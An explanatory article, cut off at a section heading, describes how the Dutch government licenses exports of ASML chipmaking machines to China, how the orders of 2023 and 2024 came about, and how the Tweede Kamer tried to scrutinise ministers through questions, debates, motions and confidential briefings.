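# Dutch parliamentary debates and ministerial letters on ASML export controls

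## Who decides on ASML's export licences, and how parliament can check the minister

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Exporting its most capable machines from the European Union requires a licence from the Dutch government. Since 2022, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament (the Kamer for short), has repeatedly discussed which machines should need a licence and what China should be able to buy. The minister for foreign trade decides on the licences and answers to the Kamer for those decisions. The Kamer has no part in making them, but it can ask questions, hold debates and make requests. How effective these are depends a good deal on how much the government tells it.

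A lithography machine projects the pattern of one chip layer onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and repeats this for dozens of layers. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines it can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre laser light and a film of water between lens and wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use 13.5-nanometre light, and makers of the most advanced chips depend on them. Most of the Kamer's debates on ASML are about the older DUV immersion machines, because a chipmaker without EUV can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times.

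Governments treat chipmaking machines as dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, because chips go into both refrigerators and weapons. Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, made this argument to the Kamer in *Wapenexportbeleid* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2022), a letter dated 1 December 2022. She added that Dutch companies hold a unique place in the supply chain. Computable (2024) reported that the ministry later argued for controlling more DUV machines because a buyer could combine them with technology from other countries to make advanced chips, which can be very important in advanced military applications. The Dutch rules specify products and do not name a destination country, but Computable described the measure as aimed in practice at China, where ASML earns a sizeable part of its revenue.

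### One application, step by step

Suppose ASML wants to sell an immersion machine to a chipmaker in China. *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the annual export control report of the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, describes how the application would proceed. Before the contract is final, ASML can file a trial application (a *sondage*) to learn whether a licence is likely, but a favourable reply gives the company no rights. If ASML is unsure whether the machine needs a licence, it can ask for a classification, which specialists from Customs and the ministry decide based on the technical data.

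ASML submits its formal licence application to the Central Import and Export Office (CDIU), a part of Dutch Customs. The CDIU issues licences in the minister's name and under the ministry's policy supervision. It decides routine cases itself, following a work instruction. For dual-use goods, these are mainly exports to countries in the same international control regime, a group of states that agree on what to control. The CDIU must pass politically sensitive applications to the ministry. An application to export an ASML machine to China would go to the ministry both because it is politically sensitive and because China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime that covers chipmaking equipment. Since the CDIU carries out policy but does not set it, an MP who objects to a licence has to take the matter up with the minister.

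Ministry officials estimate the risk of what Dutch policy calls undesired end use. They consider the product and its possible uses, whether the stated use is plausible, who the end user is, and the destination country, including any UN or EU sanctions against it. According to Schreinemacher's letter, they use both secret and public sources, including reports from the AIVD and MIVD, the civilian and military intelligence services. If a dual-use product is intended for conventional military use, they also apply the EU's eight criteria for arms exports. For chip technology, the cabinet has had an additional framework with three strategic goals since December 2020. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken told the Kamer that how officials weigh those goals can change over time. This gives the minister a lot of discretion, and outsiders cannot predict the outcome of a case from the published criteria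 alone.

The minister then grants or refuses the licence. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), summarising the June 2023 order on chipmaking equipment, likewise wrote that the exporter applies to Customs and the minister makes the final decision. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, as the ministry has stressed. The Netherlands records refusals in an EU database, and any member state that receives a similar application must consult the Dutch before deciding.

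Not every shipment goes through this process. An individual licence covers one export to one end user, but a global licence covers many transactions, often to several countries. Under a global licence, the exporter checks each transaction for undesired end use, following an internal compliance programme that the government has approved. This distinction accounts for much of what is missing from the public figures.

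### Why the Kamer does not vote on a new control

The Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government gazette, explains that EU Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation, applies directly in the member states. Annex I of the regulation lists the products that need a licence to leave the EU. Article 9 lets a national government require licences for products outside that list for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, other member states can then require a licence for the same product if they have told the exporter that it may be meant for a use of concern.

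In Dutch law, the next level is the *Besluit strategische goederen*, the decree on strategic goods, which falls under the General Customs Act. The last level is a ministerial order, a rule that a minister issues under existing law. One such order is the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), published in the Staatscourant. Its preamble cites only Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation and article 4 of the decree as its basis.

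Parliament votes on statutes, but not on the decrees and ministerial orders below them. The cabinet amends the decree by royal decree, as it did in August 2021 to fit the new EU regulation, in the Staatsblad's *Tijdelijk uitvoeringsbesluit herziening Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2021). The minister can sign an order alone. In 2024, the cabinet had to send the Kamer a bill to amend two acts on strategic services and economic offences, but the minister put new chip, quantum and 3D-printing products under control by signing an order on 11 October. The government's letter to the Kamer about new national controls is dated 18 October. The Kamer had six weeks to protest before the order took effect on 1 December, but it had no vote that could have stopped it.

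Hanneke Boerma, the state secretary responsible for trade in mid-2025, defended the use of a national order in *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025), her letter to the Kamer with the annual report. She wrote that technology in these sectors moves fast and that the cabinet wanted the same controls across the EU in due course. That is a fair reason for acting nationally before the EU does, but a weaker one for acting without a parliamentary vote, which Dutch law does not require.

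### What MPs can do instead

Article 68 of the Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of either house the information they ask for, unless that would harm the interest of the state. Most of the Kamer's tools for checking ministers rely on this right, and disputes are usually about whether the exception applies.

MPs check the minister mostly through written questions. Any MP can send them, and the minister must answer in writing, normally within three weeks. The ministry's list of parliamentary papers for 2024 includes five sets of answers to questions about ASML. The minister decides how full an answer is, and often when it comes, which weakens this check. Sarah Dobbe of the Socialist Party asked about arms licences for the United Arab Emirates on 5 March 2026 and received a reply on 21 April. In the published exchange, Dobbe and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP)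 aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), she asked why the Kamer had not heard about the licences. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister since early 2026, replied that the cabinet keeps to its agreements on informing the Kamer, and that these licences fell outside them.

Under the fast-track agreement he meant, the cabinet has since 2012 informed the Kamer within two weeks when it licenses the final export of a complete military system worth more than €2 million to a country outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners. One of the three cases in 2024 was a radar for Egypt. An ASML machine can cost many times the €2 million threshold, but it is not a military system, so the Kamer has no comparable right to be told about the export of a lithography machine to Shanghai.

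Question time, on Tuesdays, is quicker. An MP whose subject the Speaker selects can question a minister in person about the week's news. But the session is short, and a minister can decline to discuss individual companies. Sjoerdsma did so with reporters in June 2026, after American officials alleged that an advanced ASML machine had reached China in breach of the restrictions. ASML denied the allegation. According to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026), he said he could not go into individual cases and called the controls "incredibly robust". He also volunteered that the Dutch state was taking no action at that moment, which nobody could have compelled him to disclose.

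Committee debates give MPs more time, and the minister has to respond to follow-up questions. The main debate on export control is based on the annual report, so it takes place long after many of the licensing decisions. The Kamer debated the 2024 report on 3 September 2025, when a licence from January 2024 was already twenty months old. MPs also have to cover many other subjects in that time. The agenda in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, included a licence for military equipment for Indonesia. Ruben Brekelmans attended as minister of foreign affairs. The Kamer keeps track of promises made in debates. One made that day, to report in writing on faster licensing by the end of the year, was still open on 12 January 2026, according to a status list on 1848.nl (2026), a site that collects parliamentary documents.

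A minister can also tell MPs that the documents they want do not exist. In a committee debate in late 2024, transcribed on berthub.eu, Dobbe demanded letters about certain export licences from Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor. Klever answered that there were none, because the licences had not met the four conditions for a fast-track notice. In December she did send the Kamer a letter about them.

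The Kamer can use a motion to state a collective position. A minister who ignores a majority risks losing its confidence, but in law a motion is only a request. Dobbe's motion of 14 January 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2026), "requests" the government not to join a treaty on arms exports until it can meet a condition. Motions have worked best for getting information from the government. The €2 million threshold came from a motion that the MP Joël Voordewind and others tabled in December 2011, which is some reason to think a majority could obtain a similar notice for chip machines.

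MPs also receive information they may not repeat. When a committee asked for an explanation of chip export policy in November 2022, Schreinemacher sent a public letter with a confidential annex, which only members could read, at the Kamer's information desk. Two confidential briefings followed within days. Members probably learn more this way than from any public answer, but they cannot quote the information in a debate, check it with an outside expert or use it to explain their vote. The cabinet can keep some details secret and still publish others. On military aid to Ukraine, it sends a detailed confidential annex and, since April 2023, a public list alongside it.

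In June 2026 the trade committee proposed asking the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, to study how the government applies its licensing criteria and how it could inform the Tweede Kamer better (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2026). Auditors, unlike MPs, can read the files at the ministry and at Customs. Their previous study covered only goods in transit. But the request emphasises human rights and does not mention chip machines.

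### Looking for ASML in the published figures

The government publishes an annual report, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Reporting practices with regard to military and dual-use goods* also lists monthly overviews of military and dual-use exports. The latest annual report, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2025* (2026), went to the Kamer on 30 October 2026. The cabinet had promised it by the third quarter, according to its planning list on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house.

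For 2024, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken counted these dual-use licences:

| Type of licence | Number granted | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, outside the EU | 611 | 352 |
| Global | 186 | 32,776 |
| Within the EU | 53 | 1,144 |
| Catch-all (goods not on a list) | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 855 | 34,280 |

The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) puts all dual-use exports that member states authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion. The Dutch total would be around 44 per cent of that, if both totals count the same things. The ministry refused 13 applications.

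Some of the figures conflict. The ministry valued all the refusals at €14 million, but its table lists a single refused global licence at €95 million. According to the annual report, the number of licences fell from 898 in 2023 to 855 in 2024. Boerma told the Kamer in the covering letter that it had risen slightly, and an internal note on Officiële bekendmakingen (2025), the government's publications site, gives the two numbers in reverse order. The table adds up to 855 for 2024, so the fall is almost certainly right. An MP who read only the letter would have gone into the September debate thinking the number had risen.

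Readers cannot directly identify ASML's licences to China in the annual report, because its dual-use tables do not name exporters. Its map of licences by destination covers only individual licences, about one per cent of the total value, because the ministry cannot divide a global licence among the countries it covers. A separate table of actual exports does include global licences. South Korea ranks first with €4.5 billion, followed by the United States and Taiwan, which looks very much like a list of EUV customers. China ranks sixth with €250 million, which is surprisingly little given that ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025 and has a big Chinese business.

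The ministry's count of 855 licences may leave out those granted under the Dutch national orders on chip equipment, which cover the DUV immersion machines. In its report, the ministry describes the 855 as licences it granted under the EU regulation, and the national orders carry no reporting duty like the one in that regulation. Many older machines needed no Dutch licence for most of 2024.

The monthly lists come closer to showing single transactions. Open State's *Overzichten wapenexport gecombineerd*, a dataset last updated in 2019 that combines them, has columns for date, description, destination and value, but none labelled for the exporter. Readers may still be able to identify ASML's exports, because a costly lithography system bound for China could hardly come from any other company in the Netherlands. This works only if the licence is an individual one and the ministry has put it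 on the list. It would reveal one or two licences but never a total, and ministers have declined to give the Kamer the licence numbers when MPs asked for them.

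## From confidential briefings to the letter of 8 March 2023

The cabinet adopted its framework for exports of chip technology on 18 December 2020 and informed the Kamer in confidence the same day. The framework's three strategic goals are to keep Dutch goods out of undesired end use, avoid strategic dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher set them out in a public letter almost two years later, after American policy had made ASML's sales to China a political issue in The Hague.

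On 7 October 2022, the US government introduced rules that in principle barred American companies from exporting very advanced chips and chip technology to China. "US persons", including citizens and residents, could no longer work on advanced chip production there. The Dutch foreign ministry later told parliament that the rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. The US government also wanted the Netherlands to restrict ASML's DUV machines. On 18 November, the newspaper NRC published an interview with Schreinemacher under the headline that limits on ASML's exports to China would come only on Dutch terms. Four days later, Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, raised the interview at question time (Koekkoek, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

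### The debate of 23 November

MPs returned to the subject the next afternoon, in a committee debate on upcoming EU meetings about trade and development. None of the twelve agenda items was about chip machines. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, *Raad Algemene Zaken en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), Alexander Hammelburg of D66, a governing party, complained that he had to read NRC to find out where the policy was heading. He called NRC a good newspaper but said this was not how things should go.

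Tom van der Lee of the opposition party GroenLinks asked when the Netherlands would stop selling chip machines to China, which he said used the chips for weapons and for the surveillance and repression of its own people. He argued that ASML was close to a monopolist and did not need China to survive, so the cabinet could have decided long ago instead of waiting for Washington. Jan Klink of the VVD, the minister's own party, thought the matter was less clear-cut. He wanted to look at each case separately and warned that commercially sensitive information made it hard to discuss details. Mustafa Amhaouch of the CDA, also in the coalition, called for care rather than speed. He asked what Japan would do, since Japanese companies supplied the same machines.

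Schreinemacher listed the three goals but would not discuss the Dutch negotiating position in public. Van der Lee objected that an MP can do nothing with a confidential briefing. She answered that his job was to check her and he could use the briefing to do so. He replied that the Kamer receives information at a technical briefing but does not check the minister there. In practice he was right, because officials, who do not answer to the Kamer, were going to give the government's briefing.

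He then asked when the cabinet would decide, since he thought the date could not be secret. Schreinemacher said the talks had no deadline and the cabinet would take as long as it needed. She also said that Dutch policy on China was shifting, and that she expected to work case by case rather than set up a whole new regime. The policy she announced in March did use case-by-case decisions, but it also created a new national list of the products they would apply to.

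Van der Lee put his request into a motion that evening, asking for the outcome by 1 February 2023. Schreinemacher advised against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's plenary record, *Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*. For more information, she referred MPs to a coming confidential letter, the officials' briefing and the confidential letter of December 2020. Hammelburg saw no use in a date and preferred to hear sooner if possible. He also reminded her of their agreement that afternoon that she would keep confidential only what had to be, and she confirmed it.

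The next day, the Kamer rejected the motion, which would have set the minister a deadline, at least a political one. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* lists supporters from the Socialist Party to the far-right PVV, but none of the four governing parties. D66 also voted against it, a day after Hammelburg had complained about not being kept informed.

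### What the public letter left to the annex

In an e-mail on berthub.eu, a D66 staff member had proposed asking for a letter before 1 December so that MPs could prepare for the two briefings. Schreinemacher's letter is dated 1 December. A committee agenda on berthub.eu lists the first briefing, a one-hour session with ASML, the equipment maker ASMI, the Belgian research institute IMEC and the chipmaker NXP, at 14.30 that day. The government's own briefing was on 8 December. MPs therefore had at most a few hours to read the letter before they met the companies, and they heard the companies' view of American policy a week before they could question the ministry's officials.

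The public part of the letter explained why the cabinet thought the ordinary rules for dual-use goods were not enough for chips. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs also wanted to weigh the position of Dutch companies in the world market, the value of that position to the EU, how the supply chain ties countries together, and geopolitics. MPs had asked what other countries wanted, but Schreinemacher declined to answer because talks with foreign governments were confidential.

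She wrote that the Netherlands was trying to get clarity for Dutch companies about the American rules and was talking to Washington about their unforeseen effects on fair competition. She did not write that Washington was also asking for Dutch controls. A citizen who read only the public letter would have thought the cabinet was trying to soften the American measures. They would hardly have guessed that it might soon adopt its own, though MPs may have learned more from the annex.

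### "No policy change" in December, a reported deal in January

On 12 December the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China. Three days later Hammelburg and his party colleague Sjoerdsma, who later became trade minister, submitted twelve questions. They asked whether the cabinet had agreed to restrictions, if so why it had not told the Kamer, and what the Netherlands would get in return (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma et al., *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2022).

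Schreinemacher and Wopke Hoekstra, the minister of foreign affairs, replied on 20 December, in time for a debate the next day. They said they could not discuss talks with partner countries. They also said they would inform the Kamer of any policy change, and that none was at issue at that moment. When asked what the Netherlands would get in return, they cited the three strategic goals.

The ministers replied quickly but evasively, answering the MPs' question about an agreement with a statement about policy that did not deny a deal. A government can agree in principle to restrict exports and still say that its policy has not changed, because the rules stay the same until the minister signs an order. The public record does not show that a deal existed on 20 December, so calling the answer false would go too far.

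The two ministers from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken met the committee on 21 December for the annual debate on arms exports, with the chip letter on the agenda. Koekkoek asked the most technical questions. As she understood it, the Americans themselves had insisted in 2014 on taking DUV machines off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. She argued that most military equipment used older chips that China could already make, and that artificial intelligence needed chips from EUV machines, so she asked why DUV should be put back on the list. She suspected that the US also had economic motives. She mentioned a Bloomberg report that Japan had already given in, which she read as a way of putting pressure on the Netherlands. She wanted the cabinet to negotiate together with other European countries.

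Schreinemacher answered that the Netherlands made its own assessment and gave security the most weight. She said nothing about the history of the Wassenaar list. She also told Koekkoek that only the Netherlands could supply EUV or DUV machines. That is true of EUV, but Nikon in Japan also sells DUV immersion machines, as Amhaouch had more or less pointed out in November.

She was more forthcoming when Amhaouch asked whether these machines fell into a grey area. She said people had once thought that certain technologies could make only ordinary chips, but that a chipmaker could make advanced ones by combining them with other technologies. This was the main technical argument for the later controls, and MPs heard it in public eleven weeks before she announced them. Amhaouch objected that companies would not know where they stood if the government reassessed everything each time the technology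 changed.

Hammelburg said the framework lacked a fourth criterion, a security analysis looking five, ten or twenty years ahead. Schreinemacher thought the framework already covered this but promised to look at it with the ministers of foreign affairs and defence. On 26 September 2023, almost four weeks after the new controls took effect, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that no fourth criterion was necessary.

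At the end of January 2023, the press reported that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed with the United States in Washington to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The reports came less than six weeks after the answer to D66 and days before the deadline in Van der Lee's rejected motion. The Kamer received its letter on 8 March.

### The letter of 8 March

In a three-page letter, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs told parliament that the cabinet was preparing national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. The controls would cover the most advanced DUV immersion machines and some equipment for deposition, which lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Schreinemacher repeated the argument she had given Amhaouch about combining this equipment with other technologies.

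Russia is the only foreign country she named in the letter, which does not mention China, the United States or ASML. In December she had named both China and the United States when describing the American rules. The closest she came to mentioning American pressure was a remark that the Netherlands had held talks with international partners, and that these had also shown the need for some specific national controls. Readers could easily tell that the letter concerned ASML. The omission of the United States matters more, because MPs had been asking since November whether the cabinet was deciding for itself, and they could not judge that from the letter.

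A minister who writes to the Dutch parliament about ASML has reason to expect readers in Beijing and Washington too, which probably explains some of the letter's vagueness. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated the eventual order and three government communications with parliament into English in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

The wording of the strategic goals had also changed since December:

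| Subject | 1 December 2022 | 8 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | National security | National and international security |
| End use | Prevent Dutch goods from contributing to undesired end use, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction | The same |
| Dependencies | Prevent undesired strategic dependencies | Prevent undesired strategic dependencies in the long term |
| Leadership | Preserve Dutch technological leadership and western standards | Preserve Dutch technological leadership |

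Schreinemacher presented the March version as the framework described in December and did not mention the differences. The loss of "western standards" looks more like loose drafting than a new policy, although the phrase fits poorly with a policy that claims to single out no country. She had already left it out when she listed the goals aloud in November and again on 21 December, and in April she referred an MP to the December letter, which still contained it, for the framework. Still, the minister judges licences worth many millions of euros by these criteria, and the Kamer had two public versions with no explanation of which one applied.

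The cabinet had chosen the technologies as precisely as possible, or "surgically", to avoid disrupting supply chains unnecessarily and to take account of fair competition. But Schreinemacher gave no technical threshold, so MPs could debate whether this approach was wise but not yet whether the cabinet had chosen the right technologies. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, that it had received no exact definition of "most advanced" either. It took the phrase to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and expected no material effect on its financial outlook for 2023.

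### Why the cabinet did not wait for Wassenaar

The cabinet would have preferred an international control, which is more effective because a buyer cannot easily turn to a supplier in another country. Such a control normally starts with a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the members adopt it, the EU automatically adds the product to its list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation.

The members decide by consensus, however, and Russia is one of them. Schreinemacher wrote that agreement was unlikely because Russia could block the proposal. She had already told the committee in November that Russia belonged to three of the four export control regimes she was discussing, and that she expected little progress on adding new technologies. The Netherlands would submit proposals anyway, but these are confidential, so the Kamer could not follow what happened to them.

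At the same time, the minister would set up a national list by ministerial order, under the powers described in the previous section. Other EU countries could then adopt the Dutch licence requirement. Schreinemacher acknowledged that few countries had companies that made such equipment, so most governments had no direct reason to copy the measure, and that no one had used the provision before. She had been seeking support from the European Commission and the member states, but this fell well short of the joint European negotiation with Washington that Koekkoek had asked for.

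### Questions about China

On 28 March, Derk Jan Eppink of the right-wing party JA21 asked why the minister had not mentioned China. In Eppink and Schreinemacher's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), the minister replied that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral, meaning that the rules do not single out a country. In the same answer, she listed the country of destination among the things officials consider for each application. Both statements can be true, because the licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, but licensing decisions can differ by destination. An MP could therefore learn very little from the term "country-neutral" about who will get a machine.

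Eppink preferred a clear dividing line to case-by-case decisions, which he thought might create grey areas and even a kind of international horse-trading. Schreinemacher answered that the risk differs between transactions, even to the same country, and that the Netherlands judges each application on its own merits.

She said officials consider, for each application, the risk that a machine might reach China through a third country. She added that buyers cannot easily move such large and complex systems, and that staff from the Netherlands always have to help install them and get them working, for which the exporter also needs licences.

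The coming order would have no end date, although a minister could withdraw it once it was no longer necessary. Eppink also asked about controls on more ordinary chip technology. She wrote that the cabinet would consider them if exports turned out to harm security. Eppink had asked for answers by 4 April, the day before a debate on China, but they arrived on 11 April.

On 20 March Het Financieele Dagblad reported that the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian, had warned the Dutch cabinet, and the trade committee asked the minister for a response. Schreinemacher wrote in a short letter of 21 April, *China* (2023), that the ambassador's statements were his own responsibility and that the cabinet raised its concerns when communication between countries was not respectful. She did not tell the Kamer what, if anything, he had threatened. She put trade between the two countries at €73 billion in 2021 and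 promised to keep talking to China to explain the Dutch reasoning.

The letter's one new fact was that the Netherlands was discussing the "country-neutral" measures with other countries, including China. At the start, Schreinemacher had also promised to discuss the security considerations and the state of the decision-making, but on both she only referred back to the letter of 8 March.

### The order of June 2023

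Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June, and the government published it in the Staatscourant on 30 June as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It took effect on 1 September. The Kamer was in summer recess for much of the time in between.

The order supplied the definition that had been missing in March. It set two conditions for when a DUV immersion machine needs a licence. One is that the machine can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. The government calculates this size as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres, so they all meet this condition. Machines that use the same light without the film of water have a numerical aperture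 of at most about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, so the order does not cover them.

The other condition concerns overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an existing one. A machine meets it if the error is no more than 1.50 nanometres. Overlay is critical when a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times. Since all of ASML's immersion machines meet the condition for feature size, the overlay limit decides which of them need a licence. It set the threshold at the NXT:2000i, as ASML had expected.

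The order also covers pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask in EUV machines, and the equipment to make them. It adds three types of equipment for depositing or growing layers on a wafer, along with software and technology for everything on the list.

In the explanatory note, the government forecast 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that, from a very small number of companies. This forecast, which includes products other than lithography machines, is one of the few public indications of how many licensing decisions were involved. The government also gave its reasons in slightly more detail than in the March letter. It wrote that chips made with this equipment could contribute to advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and that uncontrolled exports could harm the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, but it did not explain what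 that long-term harm would be.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), an English statement issued with the order, Schreinemacher said it was good for companies to know what to expect. Article 5 of the order limits that certainty. The minister can withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied incorrect or incomplete information or broke the licence conditions. She can also withdraw one for reasons of national foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. The explanatory note gives no examples of such reasons, and the order does not require her to tell the Kamer when she uses this power.

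## Control of the older machines: the US rule of 2023 and Klever's decisions

The Dutch order of June 2023 left two of ASML's immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, uncontrolled because they are slightly less accurate than the NXT:2000i. Less than seven weeks after the order took effect, the US government decided that ASML needed an American licence to sell them to some Chinese factories.

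### How an American rule reached a Dutch machine

American export law can apply to a product made abroad if it contains enough American parts. For exports to China, the usual threshold, called the *de minimis* level, is 25 per cent of the product's value. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, released new rules on chipmaking equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They removed the threshold for immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres if the buyer was a factory making advanced chips, so a single American part was enough to require an American licence. The rules exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list, an exception Klever later used.

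Press reports disagreed about which machines the US rule covered. The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023) named an "NXT1930Di", probably by mistake. ASML's chief executive told analysts that the 1980Di would in principle be covered, according to the South China Morning Post's *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine*. ASML's first announcement, *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), gave no model numbers and referred only to a limited number of Chinese factories. ASML settled the matter in September 2024 by naming the 1970i and 1980i in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

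### Question time on 24 October 2023

At question time a week later, Amhaouch of the CDA asked whether the American rule meant the US could now stop a Dutch machine because of one American screw (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, official record). He also asked whether the Americans had informed or consulted Schreinemacher, and whether she had agreed. She answered that they had informed her in outline and that her officials were still studying the details. As she understood it, the rule covered a few specific DUV models and a limited number of destinations, and the US was free to decide what its own security required.

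Amhaouch had to ask Schreinemacher twice whether she had objected to the US rule. She then said that this was part of the talks with the Americans and that she did not simply share in public what was said there, so the Kamer did not get an answer. Amhaouch also complained that the Americans kept control over Dutch exports while their own chip companies asked neither Brussels nor The Hague for permission. Schreinemacher doubted that the Netherlands should want reciprocity, since it did not want its own controls to apply abroad. She agreed that Europe should act together more, but warned that many member states would not hand their powers to the European Commission.

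Hammelburg of D66 expected much sterner words. He said the Netherlands had made clear agreements with the US, which was now going much further on its own, and he asked for countermeasures. Schreinemacher replied that the EU's instrument against economic coercion did not apply, because this was not economic coercion, and that she would not want to use it anyway. The Next Web reported that she supported a countermeasure, but the record shows the opposite.

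Koekkoek of Volt thought the US had economic motives and wanted the minister to tell Washington that it had no say over these exports. Schreinemacher said that controls imposed for economic reasons would break world trade rules and that nothing in her talks with the Americans pointed to such a motive. Her first reason is weak, because governments sometimes break trade rules. The second may well be right, but MPs had no way to check it.

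She also said that the Netherlands had made a different security analysis from the Americans. So in October 2023 the cabinet did not think the 1970i and 1980i needed a Dutch licence, but less than a year later it did.

### Revoked licences and an undertaking to ASML

On 1 January 2024 ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two newer machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. A week later Zeedijk, an MP for the centrist party Nieuw Sociaal Contract, asked whether the government had revoked licences and whether Washington had requested it.

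Geoffrey van Leeuwen, who had since succeeded Schreinemacher, gave the answers dated 5 February 2024 in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), number 944 in the appendix to its 2023–2024 proceedings. He declined to comment on individual licences, so he did not confirm what ASML had told its investors five weeks before. He also declined to discuss the content of talks with other governments, but he disclosed that the Netherlands had granted "a few" licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment to China since September 2023.

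ASML had told its investors more by then. On a call in late January, finance chief Roger Dassen said the company did not expect to receive licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China. He also expected "a handful of fabs" to be refused the 1970i and 1980i, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

In March the cabinet gave ASML a formal undertaking on export control. It was part of a €2.51 billion package for the chip sector, with which the cabinet hoped to keep the company's headquarters and expansion in the Netherlands. In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), a letter to ASML dated 28 March, three members of the cabinet promised to do their utmost for an international level playing field when designing such measures. They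 also promised regular talks with the company:

- every two weeks between working-level staff
- every month with senior officials, to prepare strategy
- every three months at political level, to decide strategy and discuss progress

The government needs ASML's technical knowledge to write sensible controls, so frequent contact is reasonable. But under this arrangement a company that applies for licences also discusses the strategy behind them with ministers four times a year, while the Kamer has one main debate on export control a year.

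### The order of 6 September 2024

Reinette Klever became minister in July 2024. On 29 August, Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands wanted to limit ASML's exports to China further. Klever signed an order on 2 September, and the government published it in the Staatscourant on 6 September as the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). It took effect the next day.

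The order added one category of lithography machine to the Dutch list, covering overlay errors above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, as in the American rule. This put the 1970i and 1980i on the list. Because of the exception in the American rule, ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export these machines. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

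Toby Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, that the Dutch text adopted American wording and appeared a day after the US updated its rules. Klever had signed the text three days before that update, so either the two governments had compared drafts or the Dutch had worked from the American text of 2023.

The Netherlands regained the power to decide each application, but the American rule would apply again if a minister took these machines off the Dutch list. The exception does not require the Dutch to refuse anything, so Klever could in principle grant a licence that the US would have denied, though MPs cannot find out whether she ever did.

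The Dutch requirement is also broader in that it covers every destination outside the EU, while the American rule concerned factories making advanced chips. The government expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that, according to the explanatory note.

Klever gave security as her reason. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment. She had some grounds for saying so. Sterling linked the interest in the two models to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had made advanced chips by exposing wafers many times. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Chinese companies to make even finer chips this way, but with too many defects to be profitable. But Schreinemacher had already explained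 the danger of combining older machines with other technology in December 2022 and had still left these two models unrestricted. Klever did not tell the Kamer which new facts had changed the Dutch analysis.

### How MPs found out

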